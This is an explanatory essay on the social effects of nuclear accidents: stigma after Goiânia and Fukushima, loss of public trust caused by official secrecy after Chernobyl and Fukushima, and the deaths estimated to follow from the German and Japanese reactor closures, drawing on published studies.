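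Outsiders treated all of Goiânia as contaminated. Slovic and colleagues describe hotels elsewhere in Brazil turning away residents, pilots refusing to fly with them on board, and people throwing stones at their cars. Hotel occupancy in the region fell by 60% for six weeks. Clothing and other goods from the city sold for 40% less for 30 to 45 days, though nobody found contamination in them. The IAEA reports that sales of the state's cattle, crops and cloth fell by a quarter.

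The losses were sharp but mostly brief, and about 90% of residents told investigators that their living standards and work had not suffered much. The clean-up had a more lasting effect because it produced 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste. The IAEA directly blames that volume on the strict limits officials first set under public and political pressure, which were roughly a tenth of the lowest levels that international guidance recommended for clean-up.

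### Images of Yucca Mountain

In 1987 the US Congress chose Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles from Las Vegas, as the only candidate site for storing the country's most radioactive waste. Nevada's officials wanted to know whether the project would frighten away tourists. Asking people directly was unreliable, because few can predict how a nuclear waste store would affect their holidays years later. Psychologists therefore studied the images that such a store brought to mind.

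In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, Slovic, Flynn and Layman describe telephone surveys in which 3,334 people said the first things they thought of when they heard "underground nuclear waste repository". They gave exactly 10,000 answers, and more than 56% fell into two categories, negative consequences and negative concepts. "Dangerous" came up 539 times, "death" 306 and "safe" 37.

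This shows strong dislike, but "dangerous" is an accurate description of the waste. Whether the dislike would spread to Las Vegas is a harder question. In a related study, Slovic and colleagues asked people in Phoenix, Arizona, for images of several cities and states, had them rate each image from −2 to +2, and added up the ratings. The totals predicted people's favourite holiday city 55% of the time, against 25% by chance. The researchers reached some of the same people 16 to 18 months later, and those who had given a place a higher total were more likely to have gone there on holiday.

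About 10% of respondents gave a nuclear image for Nevada, usually because of the nuclear weapons test site there. Their average total for the state was 0.18, compared with 2.56 for everyone else. But people who already disliked Nevada may have been more likely to think of bombs. Only two of the more than 1,500 images given for Las Vegas were nuclear, and the city's tourism had boomed during decades of nuclear tests nearby. The researchers replied that the test site was closed and secret, whereas tens of thousands of waste shipments would be visible to the public. Nobody has been able to test their prediction because the repository never opened.

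### Reputational damage and Fukushima's food

In Japan, losses from this kind of avoidance are called *fuhyo higai*, usually translated as "reputational damage" but literally closer to "harm from rumours". The term implies that the goods are safe and that talk did the damage. Under Japan's 2011 compensation guidelines, however, TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, had to pay for such losses where it was reasonable for an ordinary person to avoid the goods. That rule was sensible in 2011, when inspectors were still finding milk, vegetables and beef above the limits for radioactivity.

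The price of Fukushima's peaches fell by roughly half from 2010 to 2011, then regained much of the loss over the next few years. Its beef sold for close to the national average before the accident and was still around 10% below it at the end of the decade. By then, safety was no longer a good explanation for the lower price. From 2012 the prefecture tested every bag of its rice for radioactivity, about ten million a year, and found none above the limit in the harvests of 2015 to 2019.

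In surveys by Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency, the share of shoppers who hesitated to buy Fukushima food because of radiation fell from about 19% in 2013 to about 5% in 2024. Prices may have lagged partly because of traders. The agriculture ministry found that wholesalers and retailers tended to overestimate their customers' reluctance. Growers elsewhere had also taken over the shelf space. A low price in 2019 is therefore weak evidence that many shoppers were still afraid.

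### Treated water and the import bans

Water that has touched the damaged Fukushima reactors passes through filters that remove most radioactive substances, but not tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. TEPCO began releasing the stored water into the Pacific on 24 August 2023. People's Daily's *Japan begins 25th release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater into ocean* (2026) reports that the 25th batch, about 7,800 tonnes containing 1.4 trillion becquerels of tritium, began flowing on 26 October 2026.

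The water contains about 180,000 becquerels of tritium per litre, and TEPCO dilutes it with seawater to below 1,500 before release. Drinking two litres of this diluted water a day for a year would give a dose of about 0.02 mSv from the tritium, roughly a fifth of the dose from a return flight between Tokyo and New York. The ocean dilutes the water much further before it reaches any fish.

China banned all Japanese seafood on the day the releases began, Hong Kong banned seafood from ten prefectures, and Russia followed China in October. South Korea's ban on fish from Fukushima and seven nearby prefectures dates from 2013, before the releases. In September 2024 Japan agreed to let China take part in independent sampling, and in June 2025 China reopened its market to seafood from most prefectures. China halted imports again that November, during a dispute over the Japanese prime minister's remarks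 about Taiwan.

Xinhua's *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026) quotes Masanobu Sakamoto, head of Japan's national fishing federation, as saying in August 2026 that some countries and regions still restricted Japanese seafood. He also said that prices of products such as sea cucumbers had fallen, and he doubted whether the lost markets would ever fully recover.

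### Distrust, protest or belief in contagion

People who avoid a product may understand radiation well but distrust whoever tested the product. Slovic and colleagues interpret opposition to the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain this way. In their national survey, 68% disagreed that the Energy Department could be trusted to disclose accidents promptly and fully. A reading below the limit does little to reassure someone who thinks officials hide bad results.

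Avoidance can also be a protest. Sakamoto's federation opposes the water releases, but its members clearly don't think their own fish are poisonous. China's second import ban followed a dispute about Taiwan rather than the discovery of a contaminated sample, which suggests its government was using the ban as leverage. The ban is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese shoppers believe.

An experiment could separate these motives. Shoppers who distrust the tester should return after a clean result from a laboratory they trust. Those protesting a policy should return when it changes, whatever the test results. Those who think of radiation as a contagion might not return in either case.

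The objection is stronger for fish than for people. Someone may refuse fish to protest against a policy or because they distrust the laboratory that tested it, but neither reason explains why a hotel turned away a family from Goiânia or why a child told a classmate from Fukushima to stay away. *The “GU-GU-RU” project to eliminate discrimination*, which describes a Japanese campaign, compares such treatment to discrimination during epidemics. But people may have a medical reason to avoid an infected person during an epidemic, because that person can pass on the disease.

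### What reduced stigma

The IAEA reports that residents of Goiânia judged whether their homes were really clean by whether the clean-up workers accepted water or coffee from them. Officials took journalists along on the clean-up, ran a 24-hour telephone line and handed out 250,000 pamphlets. Prices recovered within weeks, but they might have done so without these efforts once news coverage faded.

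Food testing probably helped in Fukushima, where fewer shoppers hesitated to buy the region's food each year as clean results accumulated. Testing helped prices less, perhaps because traders also had to change their minds. Compensation replaces lost income but doesn't bring back buyers, and Sakamoto called it insufficient. The Japan Times' *Three years on, Fukushima’s fishers still deal with impact of treated water* (2026) reports that the region's fisheries were still waiting for long-term solutions.

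Teaching people about radiation is a popular remedy for stigma, but little evidence supports it. *Association between Health Literacy and Radiation Anxiety among Residents* found that in the evacuated areas, people who had trouble finding and using health information reported more discrimination and prejudice. The link did not appear in other areas. Even if the link is causal, teaching the victims would not change how their new neighbours behave, and the study suggests educating the general public too.

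Official help can add to stigma by labelling people as exposed. After Chernobyl, governments classed people in the affected areas as "sufferers". *Mental Health Consequences of the Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima* quotes the Chernobyl Forum's view that this encouraged them to think of themselves as helpless invalids. In Japan, some parents who had survived the atomic bomb did not apply for booklets that would have given their children free healthcare, because they feared the booklets would single the children out.

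Sakuma told Reuters that open discrimination against atomic bomb survivors is now extremely rare. Attitudes may well have improved, but the survivors' age may also explain the change. They were 86 on average by then, and few were still looking for a job or a spouse.

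## Secrecy, reassurance and the loss of trust after accidents

Shoppers who refuse food that has passed a safety test often distrust whoever tested it. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) blamed conflicts over how to manage risk on distrust rather than public ignorance, and argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create.

### Forty-five news stories about a reactor

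Slovic and three colleagues asked 103 students how much each of 45 imagined news stories about a large nuclear plant in their community would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reanalysed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, and good news raised it by 3.07. If the ratings added up, three good stories would roughly make up for two bad ones. The difference is much smaller than one would expect from Slovic's remark that a single mishap can destroy trust "in an instant".

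Stories about falsified records, drunken employees and a covered-up problem were among the most damaging to trust. A story about a serious accident that the staff brought under control was among the least damaging. The story that helped trust most was about a local board with the authority to close the plant. Dishonesty seems to have reduced the students' trust more than danger did.

Part of the asymmetry between good and bad news comes from what people already think of an industry. Eiser and White attributed the same 12 events to either a nuclear company or a drug company, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news had more effect than good news for the nuclear company, but less for the drug company. In *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 Britons about genetically modified food. People with firm views interpreted events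 to fit those views, but undecided people still gave bad news more weight.

Two recent experiments in China tested the principle in settings unrelated to nuclear power. Liang (2026), in *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?*, had 1,973 people read a news story about a cook who changed the frying oil daily, a story about a restaurant manager who didn't change it for a long time, or no story. The bad story lowered trust in people generally by 0.43 standard deviations, and the good one raised it by 0.23. Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023), in *Vulnerability or resilience?*, had 286 students play a money game. A partner's selfish choice reduced players' willingness to take a chance on the partner more than a fair choice increased it, though the result only just reached statistical significance. When the researchers only described the partner's behaviour, good and bad information had equal effects. This is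 hard to reconcile with Slovic's study, which also only described events, unless his student participants' dislike of nuclear power explains his result.

### Pripyat and the May Day parades

Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. Vladimir Gubarev, a journalist who wrote a secret letter to the Communist Party's leaders, said the radiation situation in Pripyat, the plant workers' town, "was clear within an hour". Yet the first official report to the Politburo, included in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), called evacuation unnecessary. In *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4*, Higginbotham describes a report in which the plant's director greatly understated the radiation, so Moscow may have been misled for some hours.

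At 8 p.m. that evening the Ukrainian government secretly ordered preparations to evacuate. According to *P.P. Volkov's Report to the Central Committee of Ukrainian Communist Party* (1986), 1,125 buses reached the area at 4 a.m. on 27 April, but the evacuation did not begin until after 1 p.m. A secret notice in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1986) gives the radiation level at the city limit at 8 a.m. as up to 18 microroentgens per second, or about 0.65 mSv an hour. Ten hours outdoors at that level would give a person about 6.5 mSv, roughly two years of natural background radiation, not counting any radioactive iodine they breathed in.

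Residents knew none of this. The CIA's *The Chernobyl' Accident* (1987) reports that schools and shops stayed open on 26 April, and that health officers measuring radiation at the hospital denied there had been an accident. Officials feared a panic, so they eventually gave residents less than an hour's notice to leave and no further information. Valery Legasov, a leading Soviet nuclear scientist, later said that delaying the evacuation had protected people because the plume had crossed the likely evacuation route. That might justify keeping people in Pripyat, but it does not justify letting them walk about outside.

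The Soviet news agency first announced the accident, briefly, on the evening of 28 April, after Sweden had detected the fallout and demanded an explanation. Kyiv, a city of 2.5 million about 100 km away, got no public warning for nine days, and its May Day parade went ahead. A Soviet reactor designer later told an Italian newspaper, "we could not cause terror in Kiev." Festivities also went ahead in the town of Chernobyl, 15 km from the reactor. Some of the buses used to evacuate Pripyat went back to Kyiv for the holiday, then returned on 3 and 4 May to evacuate Chernobyl.

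The parade probably did little harm to health. Radiation in Kyiv at the time reached a few milliroentgens an hour, so three hours in the street would have given a dose of about 0.1 mSv. Official silence about food did more harm, because children went on drinking the milk that caused many of the later thyroid cancers. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, was advising Ukrainian listeners on diet and handling vegetables while their government said almost nothing.

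Secrecy also made true statements hard to believe. By 30 April, police informants were hearing rumours of up to 600 deaths. American intelligence analysts called the official figure of two "preposterous", but two people had in fact died on the first day.

The concealment continued after the emergency. On 8 May the health ministry secretly raised the permitted exposure of the public tenfold, and allowed up to fifty times the old limit in special cases. Governments can have good reasons to accept higher doses after an accident, but people can't weigh those reasons if they don't know about the change. On 21 May Ukrainian doctors received a coded telegram ordering them not to mention radiation in the diagnoses of exposed patients who lacked signs of acute radiation sickness, and to record a vague circulatory and nervous complaint instead. That summer, according to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya,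 2020), the Politburo heard that the reactor's design was dangerous. The KGB then classified the true causes of the accident as secret.

Later health ministers insisted that radiation had made few people ill. Except for the groups that received high doses, much of the evidence supports them, but the false diagnoses had made some of the records that could have shown this unreliable. Higginbotham finds that distrust of Soviet scientists was widespread by July 1989. The CIA had an interest in finding Soviet failures, but its 1987 account of lost confidence agrees with these Soviet documents.

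### Sheep farmers in Cumbria

British officials misled people after Chernobyl, though they kept little secret. Heavy rain in early May 1986 washed radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria, north Wales and Scotland. Ministers said the fallout posed no risk to health in Britain. But on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and Wales, and told farmers the ban would last about three weeks.

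The best-known account of what followed is *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), for which the sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed Cumbrian farmers. The three-week forecast assumed that caesium would behave as it does in lowland clay, which binds it so that plants take up little. In the peaty, acid soils of the hills, caesium stays available to grass, so the sheep kept eating it. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely. The last British restrictions ended in 2012, after 26 years.

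Many farmers suspected that some of the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists replied that they could identify Chernobyl's caesium by its ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137. Caesium-134 loses half its radioactivity in two years, while caesium-137 takes 30, so old fallout contains almost no caesium-134. But after further measurements, scientists attributed only about half of the caesium to Chernobyl, and the rest to bomb tests and other older sources, including the 1957 fire. The farmers had been partly right about the source. They also suspected a cover-up, which the measurements did not prove.

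The farmers also knew things the scientists had not asked about. Researchers fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. Farmers warned that penned hill sheep would lose condition, and the researchers later abandoned the experiment. Advice to keep lambs in the valleys for longer did not account for how little grass the valleys had.

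Wynne studied one area and did not measure trust before the accident, and the farmers were losing money, which would have made them less patient anyway. But the evidence that the forecast failed does not depend on their memories. Hurlbert and colleagues cite Wynne's broader argument that the problem is scientific institutions that do not open their work to question. In Cumbria, officials could have said that the three-week forecast was a guess based on different soil. The ban would have been just as costly, but extending it would have looked less like breaking a promise.

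### What Japanese officials said in 2011

Japan had a computer system called SPEEDI for forecasting where radioactive material would drift. The forecasts required data on how much the reactors were releasing, but the instruments for measuring this had failed. Operators instead assumed a release of one becquerel an hour, which let them forecast the direction of drift but not the dose. The government published no results until 23 March, although the American military had received some on 14 March. Many people from the town of Namie had fled north-west to Tsushima, where heavy fallout fell on 15 March. Namie's mayor later told the *New York Times* that withholding the forecasts was akin to murder.

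Two official inquiries judged the forecasts differently. The Japanese parliament's independent commission, which called the accident "man-made" in July 2012, thought them too unreliable for drawing evacuation zones. The government's own investigation concluded that they could have helped people choose when and in which direction to leave. Both conclusions can be right, since a family choosing a road mainly needs to know the wind direction. The parliamentary commission also surveyed evacuees and found that only about 20% of residents in the plant's host town knew of the accident when the government issued its first evacuation order.

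Officials also avoided the word "meltdown". A spokesman for the nuclear regulator said on 12 March that fuel in the first reactor might be melting, and his agency soon replaced him at the briefings. TEPCO spoke of "core damage" until May, when it acknowledged that fuel had melted in all three reactors. Its manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5% of the core, and by 14 March its engineers estimated that the damage had passed that level. In 2016 a panel appointed by TEPCO found that the company's president during the accident had ordered staff not to use the word. TEPCO then apologised, and its new president agreed that there had been a cover-up.

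The phrase "no immediate effect on health" was different because it was accurate. Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman, used it about radiation levels and contaminated food, and the doses were far below those that cause radiation sickness. But the phrase covers only effects with a threshold dose. It leaves out cancer, which parents were worried about, and to them it could easily imply a later effect. The parliamentary commission criticised the government for not explaining what the phrase meant for residents.

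### Twenty millisieverts for schoolchildren

On 19 April 2011 the education ministry announced that schools in Fukushima could use their playgrounds normally if the radiation outdoors was below 3.8 microsieverts an hour. It started from a dose of 20 mSv a year and assumed that a child spends 8 hours a day outdoors and 16 indoors, where buildings cut the radiation to 40%:

3.8 × (8 + 0.4 × 16) × 365 = about 20,000 microsieverts, or 20 mSv

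Twenty mSv a year was the lowest value in ICRP's band for emergencies and the highest in its 1 to 20 mSv band for the recovery afterwards. The ministry presented it as an upper bound and expected real doses to be lower. By the LNT formula, a dose of 20 mSv adds about a 1 in 900 chance of cancer for an average person, and more for a child.

Toshiso Kosako, a radiation safety specialist at the University of Tokyo and an adviser to the prime minister, resigned in tears at the end of April. He said that few of Japan's 84,000 nuclear workers received 20 mSv in a year, and that he could not, as a scholar or as a human being, accept such a dose for small children. Parents protested outside the ministry in May, and on 27 May it said it would aim for 1 mSv a year at school and help pay to remove contaminated soil from playgrounds.

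Kosako's resignation was powerful because the government itself had chosen him as an expert. The ministry could defend a temporary limit above 1 mSv, since closing schools also harms children. But when it found money for cleaner playgrounds within six weeks, parents had reason to conclude that its 20 mSv limit had never been as low as reasonably achievable.

### The contradiction between rule and reassurance

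Suppose the public limit is 1 mSv a year and an accident exposes a town's residents to 5 mSv a year. If an official calls the town safe, residents will ask why the limit was 1 mSv. If the official says the extra risk is small, residents may remember hearing that no dose is safe. Tightening the limit doesn't solve the problem, because it can make the old limit look dangerous, as happened with Japan's food limits in 2012.

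Under LNT, a dose limit marks a tolerable risk, not a level below which doses are safe. Regulators can therefore reasonably raise it after an accident, when avoiding the dose would disrupt people's lives much more. The extra 4 mSv in the example adds about one chance in 4,500 of cancer for each year of exposure. An official could give that figure, explain what people would lose by leaving and say when the dose should fall. But raising the limit is hard to explain to frightened people after officials have spent decades telling them that doses below the limit are safe.

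LNT's critics are right that a threshold would make reassurance simpler. If regulators had good evidence that 20 mSv was harmless, Kosako would have had little to object to. But a threshold reassures only people who believe the measured doses, and American officials who assumed one in the 1950s still lost credibility over fallout. LNT also doesn't explain the worst failures here, such as hiding a meltdown and leaving Pripyat's schools open.

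### Does candour work better?

Eiser and White tested openness by having 64 people rate eight events at a nuclear plant. Managers either recognised a danger, missed one, raised a false alarm or correctly judged that all was well, and they were either open about it or not. Openness raised trust by 0.22 points on average and concealment lowered it by 0.80. Trust fell by far the most when managers hid a mistake that left people in danger. Managers who admitted ignoring a corroded tank before a toxic leak lost much less trust, and those who openly raised a false alarm gained some. White and Eiser (2006), in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, call this the "False Alarm Effect". People may see one false alarm as a sign of care, but the experiment didn't test how they would react to repeated ones.

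Other experiments also suggest that openness builds trust. *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations* (Conchie and Burns, 2008) found that open communication about risks at work helped to build trust among 393 student nurses. *Open and transparent research practices and public perceptions of the trustworthiness* (Landrum, Hilgard and colleagues) found that reports of open research made both universities and companies working on genetically modified crops seem more trustworthy. None of the participants in these studies had to decide whether to leave home after an accident.

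The evidence from Fukushima is more realistic but less controlled. Within weeks of the accident, volunteers founded Safecast, mounted Geiger counters on cars and published every reading with its location. They have since logged well over 100 million readings. Their maps showed that radiation could differ greatly between neighbouring streets, which official averages had hidden, but the overall pattern broadly matched government surveys from the air. An independent check that confirms the official numbers should make them easier to believe. However, Safecast did not measure trust, and its volunteers were self-selected.

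ICRP began a series of public dialogues in Fukushima in November 2011, where residents, doctors, officials and foreign specialists discussed living with contamination. Many residents also wore personal dosimeters and could see which activities gave them most of their dose. In a related 2014 project, 216 high-school students and teachers in Fukushima, elsewhere in Japan, France, Poland and Belarus wore the same device for two weeks. The range of doses overlapped between regions, and students in Fukushima could compare their own readings with those from regions that had no accident.

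Measuring doses can also lose the public's trust. Ryugo Hayano, a physicist who had helped with the school project, co-wrote two reassuring papers on doses in the city of Date. The journal retracted both in 2020 because they used data from residents who had not consented. Hayano had already admitted that one understated lifetime doses by a factor of three. *The improvised expert*, an ethnography of a 2016 workshop on food safety in Fukushima, describes officials crafting a credible public persona to cope with low trust. Officials at such a meeting could give accurate information and still leave residents no power to change a decision, whereas the board in Slovic's study could close the plant.

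Trust in the Japanese government fell from 51% to 25% among well-informed respondents between surveys by the public relations firm Edelman before and after the Fukushima accident, though the tsunami response may account for some of this. A more recent survey, *Understanding public trust in information about interim nuclear waste storage*, found that the odds of trusting official information were about a fifth as high among people worried about genetic effects of radiation as among other respondents. Their worry may have caused their distrust or resulted from it. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, notes that most research on trust uses surveys like these, which reveal little about causes.

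### When disclosure raises fear

Some evidence supports officials who fear that openness will alarm people. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* describes how large amounts of information can amplify perceived risk, and how disputes among experts increase public uncertainty and reduce officials' credibility. In the mobile phone experiments, describing precautions made people see more risk, although a sentence about scientific uncertainty had no detectable effect.

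How officials express uncertainty seems to affect trust. In 2020 the psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a range around a number reduced trust only slightly, while saying vaguely that the number was uncertain reduced it more. The topics included unemployment and migration, where a wrong figure puts no reader in immediate danger, so the effect could be larger in an evacuation.

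An honest warning may increase both trust and fear. Publishing a SPEEDI map on 12 March would probably have frightened people in Namie, but they might also have evacuated somewhere other than Tsushima.

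## Deaths and costs from closing reactors after Fukushima

After the Fukushima accident, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors almost immediately, and by May 2012 Japan had none running. Both countries had to replace the lost electricity, mostly with coal and gas, or use less. Burning coal releases fine particles that can cause fatal heart and lung disease, and people who save electricity by turning off an air conditioner or heater can die from heat or cold. Estimates of the resulting deaths range from about 1,100 a year in Germany to about 7,700 in Japan.

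Research unrelated to nuclear power also provides evidence that coal plants kill people. *The impact of PM2.5 on mortality in older adults*, a study of American coal plants that closed, found that after the closures, the concentration of fine particles fell and deaths among older people fell by 3.6%. Almost all of the benefit was among people over 75.

### Saving electricity in Japan

Nuclear power supplied about 30% of Japan's electricity before the reactors closed. Two teams of economists estimated how many people died because of the resulting shortage. One team studied electricity prices, and the other studied official campaigns to save electricity.

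Electricity prices rose most in regions that had depended heavily on reactors. In a 2019 working paper, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that people responded to higher prices by using less electricity, and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. Scaled to the whole country, that is about 1,100 a year. They found no increase in deaths from summer heat.

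*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) studied the energy-saving campaigns. The government set regional targets for cutting summer electricity use, based mainly on how much each region had relied on nuclear power. Tokyo's target in 2011 was 15%, while Okinawa, which has no reactors, had none. Officials advised people to use fans, or at least to set air conditioners no lower than 28°C, and to switch heated toilet seats to energy-saving mode. In the Tokyo and Tohoku areas, the average air conditioner setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer.

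He and Tanaka compared monthly deaths in 44 prefectures from 2008 to 2015, leaving out the three that the tsunami had hit hardest. They found that hot days killed more people where the electricity-saving target was higher. With the average target of 8.2%, an extra day with a mean temperature above 30°C caused 0.25 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 0.09 with no target. Over all hot and cold days, the effect of the targets added up to about 7,710 deaths a year, all among people over 65 and about 60% in summer.

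This total also includes the effect of higher prices, so the two Japanese estimates can't be added together. He and Tanaka calculate that prices explain only 10% to 30% of the electricity people saved in summer. That may be why the study of prices found no summer deaths.

He and Tanaka's design is good, because a region's past reliance on reactors has little to do with how well its old people cope with heat. Ambulance calls for heatstroke also rose more where electricity-saving targets were higher. But the size of their estimate depends heavily on delayed deaths. On days averaging 25°C to 30°C, the campaigns had no detectable effect on deaths in the same month. An effect appears only when He and Tanaka include hot days from the previous two months. Days in that range are 17 times as common as hotter ones, so they account for about nine tenths of the estimated summer deaths. With same-month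 effects alone, the published coefficients imply roughly 600 hot-weather deaths a year instead of 4,500 to 5,000.

Heat can weaken people who then die weeks later, so the larger figure could be right. But it is much less certain than the finding that the campaigns made very hot days more dangerous.

Some of these deaths were avoidable even with the reactors off. The government could have asked offices and factories to save more electricity while telling old people to keep their air conditioners on. Without any electricity-saving campaign, though, Japan might have had blackouts, which would also have stopped the air conditioners.

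### Burning more coal in Germany

The main study for Germany is Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha's *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022). They trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable generation and transmission limits. They then ran the model twice, once with the closures and once with the reactors still operating.

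In *Out of phase*, an article about the research, Deschenes (2022) explains that coal and imported electricity replaced most of Germany's lost nuclear power, even allowing for faster investment in renewables. The team estimates the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Its 2019 working paper gave a higher figure that people still quote, $12 billion a year, which included the cost of about 1,100 deaths. A 2025 study, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, also used hourly generation data and found that the closures increased avoidable emissions.

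### From lost electricity to deaths

A simpler calculation shows where such numbers come from. German reactors generated about 140 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2010 and about 100 in 2012, a loss of 40 TWh a year. (One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours.) In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson published estimates in *The Lancet* of how many Europeans die from the air pollution caused by each TWh of electricity. For hard coal the figure was 24.5:

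40 TWh × 24.5 deaths per TWh = 980 deaths a year

The table repeats this for other replacements.

| What replaces the reactors | Deaths per TWh | Deaths a year for 40 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Lignite (brown coal) | 32.6 | 1,300 |
| Hard coal | 24.5 | 980 |
| Gas | 2.8 | 110 |
| Wind or solar | Near zero | Near zero |

The death rates are uncertain by a factor of about four in either direction, and newer plants with better filters cause fewer deaths. The replacement power source matters most, because it can change the total from about a thousand deaths to almost none. When California's San Onofre plant closed in 2012 because of faulty steam generators, gas plants in the state supplied most of the replacement power, so the closure would have caused far fewer deaths per TWh than if coal had replaced it.

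A wind farm opened after the reactors closed reduces the phaseout's death toll only if Germany built it because of the phaseout. Suppose Germany opened a wind farm in 2014 that it would have built anyway. If the reactor had stayed open, that wind farm could have replaced a coal plant. Closing the reactor kept the coal plant running, so the resulting deaths belong in the coal row.

In a similar calculation in 2019, Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato estimated that Germany and Japan could have prevented 28,000 deaths from air pollution between 2011 and 2017, or 4,000 a year, if they had cut fossil fuels instead of nuclear power. This is a fair estimate of a missed opportunity, but it assumes that each TWh of lost nuclear power could have replaced a TWh of fossil power.

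The Japanese part is more doubtful. He and Tanaka found no significant rise in particles or sulphur dioxide in regions with higher energy-saving targets, perhaps because Japan's fossil-fuel plants have strict emission standards and are far from city centres. But their test can't rule out a rise in particles of about 9%, and it would miss a rise in pollution that was equal in all regions.

Putting a dollar value on deaths adds another large assumption. He and Tanaka value the Japanese deaths at $10.3 billion a year, or about $1.3 million each. They start from a standard value of $8 million per death and scale it down to reflect how many years people over 65 have left to live. The 2019 German paper attributed over 70% of its $12 billion to about 1,100 deaths, which is at least $7.6 million each. At that value per death, the Japanese deaths would cost about $59 billion a year. Counting years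 of life seems the better method, since most of the dead in both countries were old, but it would make the estimated cost of the German closures much lower.

### Would Germany have built the renewables anyway?

Defenders of the phaseout say it created the market for wind and solar power. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* argues that the closures substantially accelerated German investment in renewables, which made the technology cheaper worldwide. It concludes that the phaseout did not raise carbon emissions once these effects are counted.

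But Germany had been subsidising renewables generously since 2000, and the government could have kept the reactors and paid for the same wind farms. It is hard to know whether voters and investors would have supported as many. The benefit to other countries from cheaper solar panels could also be large, but it would not appear in German air-quality data.

Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025), in *Nuclear phase-out*, tried to estimate what Germany's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels would have been without the phaseout. They compared Germany with a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of other European countries with nuclear power whose emissions had followed Germany's before the phaseout. Germany's emissions then exceeded the synthetic country's for years. The gap began to narrow in 2017 and had disappeared by 2023, which they attribute to the growth of renewables.

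This is reasonable evidence that the damage faded, but it doesn't settle why. If Germany's subsidies would have expanded renewables faster than its neighbours' even without the closures, a Germany that kept its reactors would have emitted less than the synthetic Germany. Germany also trades electricity with countries like those in the comparison, so the closures may have raised emissions there and made the gap look smaller. An earlier study by Renuart and Li used the same method on total emissions up to 2019 and found a lasting increase.

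According to *Assessing the decarbonization of electricity generation in major emitting countries*, German coal plants produced 138 TWh less in 2020 than in 2015, a drop of 51%, while nuclear output fell by 28 TWh. Coal output could have fallen further if the reactors had kept running. But the less coal a country burns, the fewer deaths another reactor can prevent, so projecting the losses of 2012 forward to 2035 would overstate later losses.

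Even if the yearly harm has now ended, the people who died in the meantime are still dead.

### Accidents and waste

The death counts above don't subtract the deaths from accidents that closing reactors might prevent. But Jarvis and colleagues argue, with support from rough figures, that policymakers could conclude the phaseout's benefits exceed its costs only by greatly overestimating the risk or cost of an accident.

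The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with two accidents that released very large amounts of radioactive material, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 10,000 reactor-years. Germany had closed ten reactors by the end of 2017. At the world rate, those ten would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of such an accident each year. If the accident cost €200 billion, somewhat more than Japan's official estimate for Fukushima, then:

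€200 billion × 1/1,000 = €200 million a year

The lowest estimate of the phaseout's cost, €3 billion a year, is 15 times the expected annual cost of the accidents it prevents. For the two to be equal, an accident would have to cost €3 trillion, about Germany's GDP in 2015.

Some people expect costs on that scale. A 2011 study for Germany's renewable energy association concluded that full insurance for a reactor would have to cover about €6 trillion. That figure is for an extreme case, so assuming that every accident would cost that much, at the historical accident rate, would overstate the expected loss. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is worse than its average cost suggests could still reasonably pay extra to avoid it.

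Waste changes the comparison less, because closing a reactor early only prevents the waste it would have added. Germany still has to store the waste from decades of operation.

### Reactors that were never built

Cutting back on nuclear power may have done more harm after Chernobyl than after Fukushima, because Chernobyl discouraged new reactors. Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang found that reactor construction worldwide slowed sharply after 1986, with almost all of the slowdown in democracies. They estimated that the resulting air pollution took about 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States.

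The American figure looks too high. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors in 1978, after costs rose sharply and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they expected, so Chernobyl can't explain why orders stopped. The total of 141 million years of life is also hard to reconcile with other research on pollution. In 2019 Andrew Goodkind and colleagues estimated that fine particles from all human sources killed 107,000 Americans in 2011. If each lost ten years of life, that is about 1.1 million years of life annually, and reaching the total at that rate would take about 130 years. The air was dirtier in the 1980s, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

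The slowdown itself is well documented. Makarin and colleagues also find signs that fossil-fuel interests used their political influence against nuclear power after Chernobyl, so public fear was probably not the only cause, even where the accident did contribute to the slowdown.

### How much of this was fear?

Germany had decided to give up nuclear power long before Fukushima. Gerhard Schröder's government passed a phaseout law in 2002 that would have closed the last reactor in about 2022. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident a few months later, Merkel reversed the extension and again set 2022 as the end date.

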